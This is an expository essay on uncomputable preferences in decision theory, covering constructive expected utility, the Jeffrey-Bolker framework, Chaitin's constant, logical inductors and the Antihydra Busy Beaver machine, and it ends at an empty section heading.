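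A program can list the machines better than L, which are the ones that halt, but no program can list the machines worse than N, which are the ones that never halt. If the agent is instead penalised when a machine halts, no program can list the machines better than N.

All the classical axioms hold here and only the added premise fails. This conclusion relies on classical logic, in which M either halts or doesn't, even if no one can tell which. Constructive mathematics accepts "A or B" only if there is a way to establish one of them. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, shows that the classical theorem fails in constructive mathematics.

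In Prasad's example, a mathematical conjecture is unresolved at first and may later be proved or refuted. The agent prefers one prize if it is proved and another if it is refuted. While it is unresolved, she can't rank the prizes, but she isn't indifferent between them either, because she may later come to prefer one. Prasad notes that the unresolved stage can also stand for a computation that never finishes. The preferences satisfy constructive versions of the three axioms. But in this framework a utility must vary continuously with the agent's knowledge, which here forces each prize to have the same value at all three stages, so no utility can represent her preference for one prize after a proof and the other after a refutation.

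Prasad repairs the theorem by adding a premise called minimal comparability: at each stage, the agent must either strictly prefer some lottery to another or be indifferent between all of them. Utilities then exist at least locally, though they may not combine into a single function across all stages. A version of the classical theorem also holds if one instead assumes that every statement is either true or false.

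The agent with the halting preference satisfies minimal comparability, since she always prefers N to L, but she fails Prasad's version of the ordering axiom. Given that preference, the axiom requires her to be able to assert that M is better than L or that M is worse than N. She can assert neither while M is still running and it is unknown whether M will halt. The axiom therefore excludes her when read constructively, although she satisfies it in classical logic.

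### How the outcomes are named

The failure also disappears if we describe the outcomes differently. If the only outcomes are "halts" and "does not halt", a lottery is just a probability of halting. A program can confirm that one probability is higher than another by computing both precisely enough. The agent's preferences then meet Lopez-Wild's premise, and her utility is a two-line table, with 2 for "halts" and 0 for "does not halt".

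If the outcomes are endless records of machines' runs, even the first part of the premise fails. Suppose a fair coin flip decides between a run that halts at once and a run that never halts. She strictly prefers this gamble to a run that is certain never to halt. But she prefers a run that halts after a billion steps to the gamble, even though its record is almost the same as that of a run that never halts. This is true however late the run halts, so an arbitrarily small change to the record can reverse her preference.

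| What counts as an outcome | Classical axioms | Strict preferences survive small changes | A program can list strict preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Halts" or "does not halt" | Hold | Yes | Yes |
| The description of a machine | Hold | Yes | No |
| An endless record of a run | Hold | No | No |

The agent has a computable utility only in the first row, although she wants the same thing in all three rows. As before, the short table only moves the difficulty into the probabilities. The theorem does not cover this difficulty because it takes the lotteries as given.

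The classical theorems also treat the set of outcomes as given. According to Prasad, *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) instead starts from a description of the decision problem in ordinary language and derives the states and outcomes from it. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework, discussed in the next section, attaches desirabilities directly to propositions such as "M halts".

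### Standards for choosing and methods of choosing

The importance of the added premise depends on what we want from expected utility. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Lopez-Wild quotes, sees it as an account of what makes choices right, not a method of deliberation. On his view, the agent doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as someone who knew her preferences could represent them with a utility function, so the halting preference is as legitimate as a preference for arriving on time.

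Richter and Wong want a theory that agents can use, and *Computable Demand* starts from the premise "I can't use a number if I can't compute it". An uncomputable utility is of little help to them, or to a scientist who wants to predict choices.

Richter and Wong point out that a consumer with a computable utility may still have no computable best bundle among those she can afford. They prove that a computable best bundle does exist if her utility is quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

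An observer can learn little from someone's choices about whether her utility is computable. If a consumer always spends all her income and her choices never imply a cycle of preferences, some computable utility accounts for her choices at any finite number of combinations of prices and income. With infinitely many observations, there may be no such utility. Similarly, after any finite number of choices between Turing machines, a finite table of utilities, which is computable, fits the choices of an agent who cares about halting as well as her real, uncomputable utility does.

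## Computing an expectation when the utility cannot be computed

An agent who maximises expected utility needs averages, and an average can be computable even if the quantity being averaged is not. Demski's alternative to reductive utility relies on this. He would let agents value propositions such as "I press the button at some point" without first valuing complete worlds. Whether an agent can compute these values depends on her probabilities as well as what she wants.

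### Values for propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed the Jeffrey-Bolker framework in the 1960s. It starts with a set of propositions. If A and B are in the set, so are "A and B", "A or B" and "not A", and the usual laws of logic hold. Mathematicians call this structure a Boolean algebra. Each proposition A has a probability P(A), which is zero only for the contradiction. Each proposition except the contradiction also has a desirability U(A), which measures how good it would be for A to be true. If A and B can't both be true, then

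U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of a proposition is therefore a weighted average over the ways it could be true. Acts are propositions too. For the traveller going to the wedding, the desirability of "I take the fast route" is 7, the same as its expected utility, because it averages over making the connection and missing it.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out, this theory does not distinguish desirability from expected desirability. Arriving on time leaves many things uncertain, such as who else will be there, so we could divide it into more specific propositions. The equation requires only that the values of general and specific propositions be consistent, not that we calculate the general ones from the specific ones.

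A complete world would be a proposition that settles every other proposition. The framework normally assumes that there are none, because we can divide any proposition in two by adding how some coin would land if someone tossed it. Mathematicians call an algebra of propositions with this property atomless. Demski finds this realistic, since people can always add another fact to a world they are imagining. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds that the agent need not rank anything she considers impossible, which in the formal theory means anything with probability zero. Any particular endless sequence of fair coin flips has probability zero, so she never has to value one.

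As in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theory, a representation theorem connects the numbers to preferences. Bolker (1966) supplied the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*. If we write v(A) for P(A)·U(A), the averaging rule becomes v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B), so desirability, U, is a quotient of two additive quantities, as the title suggests. The theorem assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that "A or B" never ranks above or below both A and B. It also needs an axiom called impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted is there "because we need it". This axiom lets us test whether two propositions are equally probable.

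The theorem doesn't determine the probabilities uniquely. Suppose U is bounded and we shift it so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. For any small enough constant c, we can replace P(A) with P(A)·(1 + c·U(A)) and U(A) with U(A)/(1 + c·U(A)). The new functions satisfy the same rules and give the same ranking. If P and U are computable but c is not, the new probabilities are generally uncomputable. So an agent's preferences may be compatible with both computable and uncomputable beliefs.

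### A forecast of the button

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* applies these ideas to the button that is worth 10 units if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. No program can compute this utility from the endless daily record. But suppose you think the probability of a first press on day t is 1/2ᵗ⁺¹, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing.

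After n days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, against 1/2 for never. The chance that you will still press is therefore

(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ),

and your expected utility is 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10.

| Days without a press | Chance of a later press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
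| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

These values obey the averaging rule. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance of a press on day 1, which is worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of no press that day, which is worth −10/3. The average is 10/4 − 10/4 = 0, as in the first row.

You can compute every number in the table without finding out whether you press. Pressing today is worth 10, more than any value in the last column, so you should press at once. Demski offers this as an example of how to update a discontinuous preference consistently, not as a solution to the procrastination paradox. It is also odd to give your own best option such a low probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Isaac Levi thought probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, while other philosophers, including James Joyce, consider them meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

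The forecast works because you know how much probability is left. The chance of a first press after day 9 is 1/1024, so adding the chances for the first nine days gives the chance of ever pressing to within a thousandth. More generally, suppose a program can compute the chance of a first press on each day. Then it can compute the chance of ever pressing if and only if it can also find, for any positive fraction ε, a day after which the remaining chance is below ε.

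Strictly speaking, the example isn't atomless. If the propositions concern only the button, no proposition divides "I never press it" further. We can fix this by adding coin flips, or by using a generalisation by Zoltan Domotor, mentioned by Demski, that relaxes the requirement.

### A program written by coin flips

Kosoy kept the utility and changed the probabilities. Suppose fair coin flips generate a program, and a device presses the button at step n if the program halts at step n. The program runs on a universal prefix-free machine. Such a machine can run any program in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another, so it can read the flips one at a time and needs no end marker. A program L flips long has probability 1/2ᴸ.

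These histories are easy to generate. We flip a coin whenever the machine needs another symbol, write 0 for each step at which it is still running, and write 1 when it halts. The probability of a press by step n is computable. The machine reads at most one flip per step, so a program can try all 2ⁿ sequences of n flips, run the machine on each for n steps, and compute the fraction of runs that halt, which we call Ωₙ.

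The probability that the device ever presses the button is the limit of these fractions. This is Chaitin's constant,

Ω = the sum of 1/2ᴸ over all programs that halt, where L is the program's length.

If only the programs 0 and 110 halted, for example, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. On a universal machine, infinitely many programs halt, and Ω is uncomputable. To see why, suppose we could compute it to any precision.

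1. For any n, we could find a fraction r that is below Ω by less than 1/2ⁿ.
2. We then run all programs in parallel until those that have halted have a total probability above r. This must happen eventually, because the total approaches Ω.
3. Any program of at most n symbols that is still running will run forever. If it halted later, it would add at least 1/2ⁿ to the total and push it above Ω.

We could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

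Expected utility is 20Ω − 10 at the start, so it is uncomputable too, and it stays uncomputable as time passes. After n steps without a press, the chance of a later press is (Ω − Ωₙ)/(1 − Ωₙ). Since Ωₙ is a known fraction, anyone who could compute this chance could compute Ω. In Demski's forecast, the unused probability halves each day. Here it also shrinks towards zero, but no algorithm can compute how much is left.

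Kosoy asks how often a utility is uncomputable while all the relevant expectations are computable. Nobody has measured this, and it is unclear what "how often" would mean. But the example shows that it is not enough for a program to simulate the world and compute the probability of each finite stretch of history.

### Expectations that can only rise

The halting machine is an instance of a general pattern. Suppose that a program can compute the probability of every finite initial part of a history, and that the agent gets b units, where b is a positive fraction, if an event E happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that E is semidecidable, meaning that some program reads the history and halts if and only if E happens.

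Let Eₙ be the event that this program halts within n steps. The program can read at most n symbols in n steps, so we can compute P(Eₙ) by adding up the probabilities of all strings of length n on which it halts within n steps. As n grows, these probabilities rise towards P(E). The agent's expected utility, b·P(E), is therefore lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approach it from below, but not necessarily with a computable bound on the error. Kosoy's case proves that it need not be computable.

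Every lower semicomputable number between 0 and 1 can be the chance of a press. Take any program that lists increasing fractions r₁, r₂, r₃, ... that converge to that number. Let the first press happen on day 1 with probability r₁, and on each later day n with probability rₙ − rₙ₋₁. A program can compute each day's probability, and these probabilities add up to the chosen number.

If the agent loses b units when E happens, or gains b units when E never happens, the algorithm instead approaches her expected utility from above. An agent who wants life to survive in a cellular automaton can thus compute upper bounds on her expected utility that keep falling, while one who wants extinction can compute lower bounds that keep rising.

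Some of the harder preferences have expectations that aren't even limit computable. Suppose coin flips determine a program that prints digits, and the agent wants it to print only finitely many. If the probability of this were limit computable, a program with a halting oracle could compute it. The argument about Ω, with the oracle added at each step, would then give a program with a halting oracle that decides which programs print only finitely many digits, but no such program exists.

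### Giving up countable additivity

The general argument assumes that the probability of ever pressing is the limit, as n grows, of the probability of pressing by day n. This follows from countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up even when there are infinitely many events. Demski considers this rule the source of the computational difficulty. He argues that agents cannot enforce it by checking finitely many of their beliefs, and that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework doesn't need it.

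The averaging rule applies only to finite divisions. An agent who satisfies only finite additivity could give "the device presses the button at some point" any probability of at least Ω. Suppose Ω is below 0.9 and she chooses 0.9. After n steps without a press, her probability for a later press is (0.9 − Ωₙ)/(1 − Ωₙ), which is easy to compute. All her beliefs about finitely many steps are correct, and no finite set of them conflicts with the 0.9.

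But she assigns probability 0.9 − Ω to a press that happens at no particular step. The coins are fair, so the real chance of a press is Ω, and she will pay too much for a bet on one. She also learns slowly as the machine keeps running without a press. If Ω were 0.6, her probability of a press would fall from 0.9 towards 0.75 and never below it. With countable additivity, it would fall from 0.6 towards zero.

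Bolker's theorem doesn't support her either. It assumes a complete algebra, which contains a disjunction for every infinite set of propositions, and its continuity condition applies to infinite sequences of propositions. Together, these assumptions make the probabilities countably additive. An agent can keep the averaging rule without countable additivity, but then she needs another argument for representing her preferences this way.

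### Choosing without knowing the values

Choosing between acts requires comparing their expected utilities, which can be harder or easier than computing either one. Suppose one act gives you 2 units if a random program halts, and another gives you 1 unit for certain. Their expected utilities are 2Ω and 1. Simulating programs will eventually confirm that the first act is better if Ω is above 1/2, but if Ω is below 1/2, simulation alone may never confirm that, because more programs might still halt.

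The table covers the general case, assuming that one act is strictly better.

| First act's expected utility | Second act's expected utility | What a search can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Computable | Whichever act is better |
| Approached from below | Computable | Only that the first is better |
| Approached from below | Approached from above | Only that the first is better |
| Approached from below | Approached from below | Neither, in general |

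In the last row, the act that is ahead now may fall behind later, and neither lower limit tells us when to stop.

Many choices are still easy. If the random program will run whatever you do, Ω cancels when you compare acts, as does the value of a machine that is already running.

One act may also be at least as good as another in every case. Suppose you can press Kosoy's button yourself instead of leaving it to the device. Pressing it guarantees 10 units, while leaving it to the device has an expected value of 20Ω − 10, which is less than 10 because some programs run forever. Pressing is better, even though you can't compute the value of the alternative. Kosoy's example therefore shows that an expectation can be uncomputable, but not that the original decision about the button is hard.

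In other cases, rough limits are enough. Suppose you own a bet that pays 2 units if a random program halts. You simulate programs for a while. Programs with a total probability of 0.30 halt, and others with a total probability of 0.45 return to an earlier configuration, so they will run forever. Ω must then lie between 0.30 and 0.55, and your bet is worth between 0.6 and 1.1 units. You should refuse an offer of 0.5 for it and accept an offer of 1.2.

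An offer of 0.9 is harder, since the bet may be worth more or less than that. If you accept, you lose at most 0.2 units compared with keeping the bet, and if you refuse, you lose at most 0.3. You can therefore accept, knowing that any mistake is small. But no algorithm can guarantee a small loss in every choice. The earlier argument about pairs of machines shows that any algorithm that always chooses will sometimes pick a machine that runs forever over one that halts, and so lose the full 2 units.

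A commenter on Demski's post argued that people usually choose in this way. A general can't calculate the probability of winning a war from everything he knows, but he can see that some actions make victory more likely. Someone who finds a $100 bill doesn't need to work out how she will spend it before picking it up. Demski agreed that this sounds sensible but still saw an argument for computable utilities. Programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also rely on quick estimates, but they learn those estimates from feedback, and somebody or something has to evaluate finished games to provide that feedback. This objection applies to the halting preference, since a machine that runs forever never produces a final result to learn from.

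### How many agents the framework covers

Demski later separated his case into three claims: we can define beliefs on propositions without worlds, we can do the same for utility, and uncomputable utilities look less strange on this view. It is hard to see how an agent could use an uncomputable utility function if she had to apply it to worlds. But if her values are consistent expectations for propositions, there is less reason to think that a function on worlds that would justify them must be computable.

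Demski also claims that computable desirabilities cover more agents than computable utilities do. An ordinary utility function with ordinary probabilities is easy to convert into the Jeffrey-Bolker form, by using the expected utility given each proposition as its desirability. He had heard that the reverse conversion exists but relies on ultrafilters, infinite objects that mathematicians can usually prove to exist but not construct, and he had not found the proof. He therefore thinks that the two frameworks may differ only in which agents they can describe computably, but he acknowledges that he hasn't shown this in detail.

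The button forecast supports part of his claim. The history with no press has probability 1/2, and each possible day for the first press also has positive probability. Your desirabilities therefore fix the value of never pressing at −10 and the average value of a first press on any given day at 10. No continuous utility over daily records fits these numbers, so no computable one does. This result depends on recording the history day by day. If the record began with a symbol for whether you ever press, as in the earlier code, the utility would be computable.

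The other half of the claim needs a restriction. Demski assumes that computable utilities and probabilities always yield computable desirabilities. In Kosoy's example, suppose a press at step t is worth 1/2ᵗ and no press is worth 0. This utility is computable, and so is its expectation. But the desirability of "the device presses the button at some point" is that expectation divided by Ω, and it is uncomputable because Ω is. Demski's assumption holds for propositions that have positive probability and are settled within a fixed number of steps. It can fail for propositions about an unlimited future, the kind that interested him.

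It therefore matters which propositions the algebra contains. Demski leaves this open, and Kosoy criticises him for it. She wants to know what language an agent uses to form propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and she wants proofs that the resulting agent would choose well.

### Evidence, causes and a fixed prior

Alex Mennen raised two further objections in the comments. The first is that the framework seems to assume evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, rather than causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects. Jeffrey's formula weights the possible results of an act by their probabilities given that the agent performs it, so it counts an act as better for being a sign of something good, even if the act doesn't cause it.

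The difference can determine whether an uncertain halting fact cancels. Suppose a machine is already running. You get 2 units if it halts, and you may also take 1 extra unit. A predictor who is right about such choices 90% of the time chose the machine. She picked one that halts if she expected you to refuse the extra unit, and one that runs forever otherwise. By Jeffrey's formula, refusing is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and taking the unit is worth 0.1 × 2 + 1 = 1.2, so you should refuse. A causal decision theorist replies that your choice can't change the machine, so its value cancels and you should take the unit.

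Demski accepted the objection as fair, but noted that Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, favours the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework, which describes an agent's beliefs and values, from the rule she uses to choose. Jeffrey originally combined his framework with the evidential rule, but others have added causal rules to it. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) aimed to give the causal theory its own representation theorem, because the lack of one had seemed to favour the evidential theory. The objection therefore counts more against Jeffrey's choice rule than against assigning values to propositions.

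Mennen's other objection is that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework assumes a fixed prior, meaning a single set of initial probabilities that changes only when the agent learns that some proposition is true. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theory lets her compare any two lotteries, whatever their probabilities, while Jeffrey-Bolker asks her to compare only propositions she considers possible. Demski saw this narrower requirement as an advantage. Mennen thought Demski might be right about ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power, but people also change their probabilities by thinking, without any new evidence.

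This matters especially for preferences about halting. Suppose you know a machine's complete table and realize, after an hour's thought, that it must run forever. You should now be certain that it won't halt. But if your prior respected all the logical consequences of the table, it gave halting a probability of zero before you started thinking, so the framework cannot represent your uncertainty during that hour. Demski therefore bases his own position less on the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms than on logical induction, in which probabilities can change through computation alone.

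## Betting on halting with logical uncertainty

Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if a certain machine halts. You know its complete table, have run it for a long time and have searched for a proof, and you still don't know whether it halts. To price the bet you need something like a probability, but a prior that respects every logical consequence of the table can't represent your uncertainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish this logical uncertainty, which thinking alone can reduce, from uncertainty about a coin flip. They define a logical inductor, a reasoner whose probabilities change as it computes.

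### A market in sentences

A reasoner's probabilities can be modeled as prices in a stock market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

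Traders are algorithms that look for bad prices. On each day n, a trader produces a list of orders in time polynomial in n. The size of an order must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

We value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all these assignments, its possible losses stay below some fixed amount but its possible gains have no limit. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. Once the theorem is published, every share is certainly worth $1. The trader could never have lost more than it spent before that day, and its profit now grows by 50 cents a day forever.

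A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces one for any computable process that publishes theorems. Most of its properties follow from the same kind of argument. If prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that an efficient algorithm could detect, some trader would profit from it without limit. For instance, if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so the price of every sentence must converge. The researchers describe their algorithm as impractical, since it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

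### Three theorems about halting

The theorems concern sequences of machines, one for each day, whose tables an efficient algorithm can write out. The machines themselves may run for any length of time.

1. If every machine in the sequence halts, the price of "machine n halts" on day n approaches $1.
2. If Peano arithmetic proves of each machine that it runs forever, the price of "machine n halts" on day n approaches 0.
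3. If every machine runs forever, whether or not there is a proof, then for any computable function f the price of "machine n halts within f(n) steps" on day n approaches 0.

Suppose machine n counts up to a tower of n twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) and then halts. Even the sixth machine would take far too long to run. But the inductor eventually prices a share that pays $1 if the new machine halts near $1 on the day that machine appears. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying the cheap shares, waiting for old ones to pay whenever money ran short. Every share eventually pays, because a machine's completed run proves that it halts.

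The inductor satisfies all three theorems, whereas a method that priced every machine at $1 would satisfy only the first, and one that priced every machine at $0 would satisfy only the other two.

The third theorem holds even for machines that can't be proved to run forever, because running machine n for f(n) steps would refute "machine n halts within f(n) steps". The inductor learns to reject these sentences without waiting for the simulations. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that the inductor stops expecting such a program to halt soon, although it can't tell whether the program will eventually halt.

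This is consistent with the unsolvability of the halting problem. Suppose machine n computes the day-n price of "machine n halts", then halts if the price is below 50 cents and loops forever otherwise. A predictor that had to answer "yes" or "no" would be wrong. The inductor's price instead approaches 50 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing whether it will fall above or below.

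### A price that stays above zero

Some machines run forever although Peano arithmetic can't prove that they do. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports one with 372 states. For any computable deadline, the inductor's price for "this machine halts by the deadline" converges to 0, but its price for "this machine halts", with no deadline, converges to a number above 0.

The reason is that a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price approached 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for no more than $1. No published theorem ever rules out that the machine halts, so there is always an admissible assignment on which every share is worth $1. The trader would therefore be exploiting the market, by definition.

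In fact these shares are all worthless. They still count toward the trader's profit because the definition values holdings by the outcomes the axioms allow, not by what is true. Here the axioms allow a nonstandard model in which the machine halts after a number of steps larger than every ordinary whole number.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting price is at least C/2ᴷ and at most 1 − C/2ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed positive constant. These bounds allow almost any price between $0 and $1.

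This error is avoidable despite the halting problem. The earlier method of guessing 0 until M halts avoids it for every machine, but forecasts badly. It would set a price of 0 for the machines that count up to towers of twos, so traders could get free shares that are certain to pay out. The inductor forecasts such machines well but never reaches the right answer for some others.

### Estimating what a machine is worth

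The commenter who proposed the preference worth 2 units if a machine halts had logical inductors in mind. If Pₙ is the inductor's probability on day n, an agent can estimate the value of M as

Vₙ(M) = 2 × Pₙ(M halts).

A program can compute every one of these estimates, although no program computes the true value V(M).

| Machine | Limit of the estimates | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | 2 | 2 |
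| Runs forever, and the axioms prove it | 0 | 0 |
| Runs forever, but the axioms can't prove it | Strictly between 0 and 2 | 0 |

The commenter suggested that the agent could stop on any day and choose the machine that looked best that day. By the generalisation of Rice's theorem, each day's estimates still differ for some pair of machines that compute the same function, unless every machine has the same estimate that day. But if the axioms prove that two machines have the same result, their estimates converge to the same number.

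The error in the last row can lead the agent to make a losing purchase. If the limiting price is 0.1, she will go on valuing a worthless machine at about 0.2 units, and might pay 0.15 units for the right to its reward. She will never see that she has lost, because the machine keeps running. She doesn't have this problem with a bet that the machine will halt within a billion steps, because the price of that bet converges to the correct value.

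### Expecting to stop and never stopping

The same error can affect an agent's beliefs about herself. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski points out that an agent who relies on logical induction could put off pressing the button forever if waiting brings a real benefit.

Some benefits of waiting are too small to keep the agent from ever pressing. In the earlier example with a reward for waiting, pressing after T days is worth 11 − 1/2ᵀ units and never pressing is worth −9. Suppose the agent never pressed. Sound axioms could not prove that she presses, so her probability for "I never press" would converge to some number above 0, say 0.001. After six days, more waiting could gain her at most 1/64 (about 0.016) units, while a 0.001 chance of losing almost 20 units would lower her expected utility by about 0.02. So she would press once her probability had settled, which contradicts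 the assumption.

The delay can last forever if the benefit doesn't shrink. Suppose pressing is worth 11 units after a certain machine has halted and 10 units before that, while never pressing is worth −10. The machine runs forever, but the axioms can't prove it. Suppose also that the agent's probabilities converge to these:

| What happens | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The machine halts and she presses afterwards | 0.30 | 11 |
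| The machine never halts, but she presses at some point | 0.69 | 10 |
| She never presses | 0.01 | −10 |

Waiting then has an expected utility of 3.3 + 6.9 − 0.1 = 10.1, compared with 10 for pressing today. She waits, makes nearly the same calculation the next day, and ends up with −10.

The axioms can't prove that she will wait forever. If they did, her probability of never pressing would approach 1, waiting would look terrible, and she would press. They do refute each claim that she presses by a particular day, so she learns not to expect a press within n years or any other computable deadline. But she still assigns a probability of 0.99 to pressing eventually.

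Demski considers this coherent in the way that believing in nonstandard numbers is logically consistent. The agent has examined her own decision-making as well as she can, and such reasoning is always fallible. He adds that we might strongly object if a system we had built behaved like this, and he leaves open what feedback would prevent it. Logical inductors learn to predict their own current prices accurately, but the commenter with the 2-unit preference said they had not worked out whether such self-knowledge would avoid the paradox.

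### Antihydra

Antihydra is a Turing machine with six states and two symbols, and nobody knows whether it halts. It stands in the way of anyone who wants to find BB(6), the longest run of any six-state machine that halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, a contributor called mxdys reported its seemingly random behaviour in June 2024, and another, Racheline, soon worked out what it does. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, describes its behaviour as a short program:

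1. Start with x = 8.
2. If x is even, replace it with 3x/2. If x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2.
3. Halt if there have been more than twice as many odd values as even ones. Otherwise, return to step 2.

A single counter can track the halting condition. It starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even value and falls by 1 for each odd value. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1.

| Value of x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 |
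|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The rules don't seem to favour odd or even values, so we can model each value as a fair coin flip. Let r be the chance that the counter ever drops one below its present level. It does so immediately with probability 1/2. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to drop by 3, which has probability r³. Therefore

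r = 1/2 + r³/2.

The solutions between 0 and 1 are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The second is correct, because the counter rises by half a unit per value on average and so may never come back down. From level n, the chance of ever reaching −1 is rⁿ⁺¹.

On this model, the machine has a 62% chance of halting before it starts on the list and a 0.5% chance once it has passed the value 135. Researchers have now simulated 2³⁸ values, about 275 billion, and the counter has passed 2³⁷. The remaining chance of halting is less than 10 to the power −28 billion. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) gives a looser bound of 10 to the power −200 million.

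The mathematician John Conway used the word "probviously" for such cases, when probability makes the answer seem obvious although nobody can prove it. BusyBeaverWiki says that Lucy's Moonlight, by contrast, probviously halts, because it behaves like a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of halting at each one. An agent with the 2-unit preference should value Antihydra at almost 0 units and Lucy's Moonlight at almost 2. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* also lists a machine with an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of settling into a pattern that repeats forever as it moves along the tape. The agent should value this machine at about 0.8 units.

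These estimates treat a fixed calculation as if it were random, which can mislead. The five-state machine with the longest halting run, 47,176,870 steps, also repeats a simple calculation, as Brubaker explains. One number in three would make it halt, but it gets past 15 numbers first, which would happen by chance only about once in 440 tries. Researchers know this machine because it ran longer than all the others that halt, so such an unlikely run is unsurprising. The same selection effect could not make up for the odds against Antihydra halting now, which have 28 billion zeros, because there are only about 6 × 10¹⁶ tables with six states and two symbols.

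To halt, Antihydra would need some hidden regularity that favours odd values. Ruling out such a regularity seems to require new mathematics. The question resembles Mahler's Z-number problem, a long-standing open problem about the fractional parts of multiples of powers of 3/2.

A logical inductor would not necessarily give the coin-flip estimate. If efficient methods can't predict the parity of, say, the 2ⁿth value by day n, the inductor will learn to give even and odd probabilities near 1/2. But nothing guarantees that, on any one day, its probability that Antihydra halts will be close to the coin-flip estimate, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if we replace all its prices on finitely many days.

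If Peano arithmetic proves that Antihydra runs forever, the inductor's probability that it halts approaches 0 in the limit. If Antihydra runs forever but Peano arithmetic can't prove it, the limiting probability stays above C/2ᴷ. Antihydra's table has six states and two symbols and fits in 56 bits, so K is probably small. Even if K were 1,000, 1/2ᴷ would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, far more than the coin-flip estimate. Without a proof, then, the inductor would remain less confident that Antihydra runs forever than the people who study it are, unless C is extremely small.

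*At the Limits of Computability* (October 2026) uses Antihydra as an example of an unresolved machine whose behaviour has an exact, compact mathematical description. Brubaker counted 1,618 undecided six-state machines. By 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's list was down to 608, counting equivalent machines once, but it was still unknown whether Antihydra halts.

### What is true of most programs

The estimate for Antihydra relies on knowing its rules. One might hope to estimate a program's chance of halting from only its length and how long it has run. Garrabrant and colleagues cite *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), by Cristian Calude and Michael Stay, as formal support for this kind of intuition.

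Counting explains part of the result. Each of the 2ᴺ programs of N bits halts at most once, so at most one in 1,024 of the first 2ᴺ⁺¹⁰ steps is a step at which any of them halts. Late halting times are therefore rare. Calude and Stay also assume a computable probability distribution over running times. For any small probability ε, an algorithm can then compute a deadline after which a program that is still running has a chance below ε of ever halting.

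The assumption about running times is essential. Suppose that, without it, an algorithm could compute, for every N and ε, a deadline after which fewer than a fraction ε of all N-bit programs halt. If ε were 1/2ᴺ, fewer than one program, and therefore none, would halt after the deadline. We could then solve the halting problem by running each program until its deadline, because any program still running would never halt. So the theorem describes what to expect if running times follow a computable distribution, but no computable deadline is late enough for the slowest programs of every length.

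Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov (2006), in *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One*, found an algorithm that decides halting for almost all Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand end, where the head starts. Without assuming anything about running times, they showed that the fraction of these machines it decides approaches 1 as the number of states grows.

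The method runs a machine until it halts, falls off the end of the tape or returns to an earlier state. In a random table, each new state is equally likely to send the head left or right, so half of all machines fall off at the first step. If there are many states, about 5/8 have fallen off by the third step and 11/16 by the fifth. A random machine with enough states will almost certainly fall off before it repeats a state, and we then know it never reaches its halting state.

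Almost all the machines that this method decides therefore do nothing interesting. The argument also fails if the tape is endless in both directions, as it is for Antihydra, because the head has no end to fall off. An agent also rarely has to bet on a machine drawn at random, since someone usually chose the machine for a reason, often because it is hard to predict.

### Whether an agent needs a probability of halting

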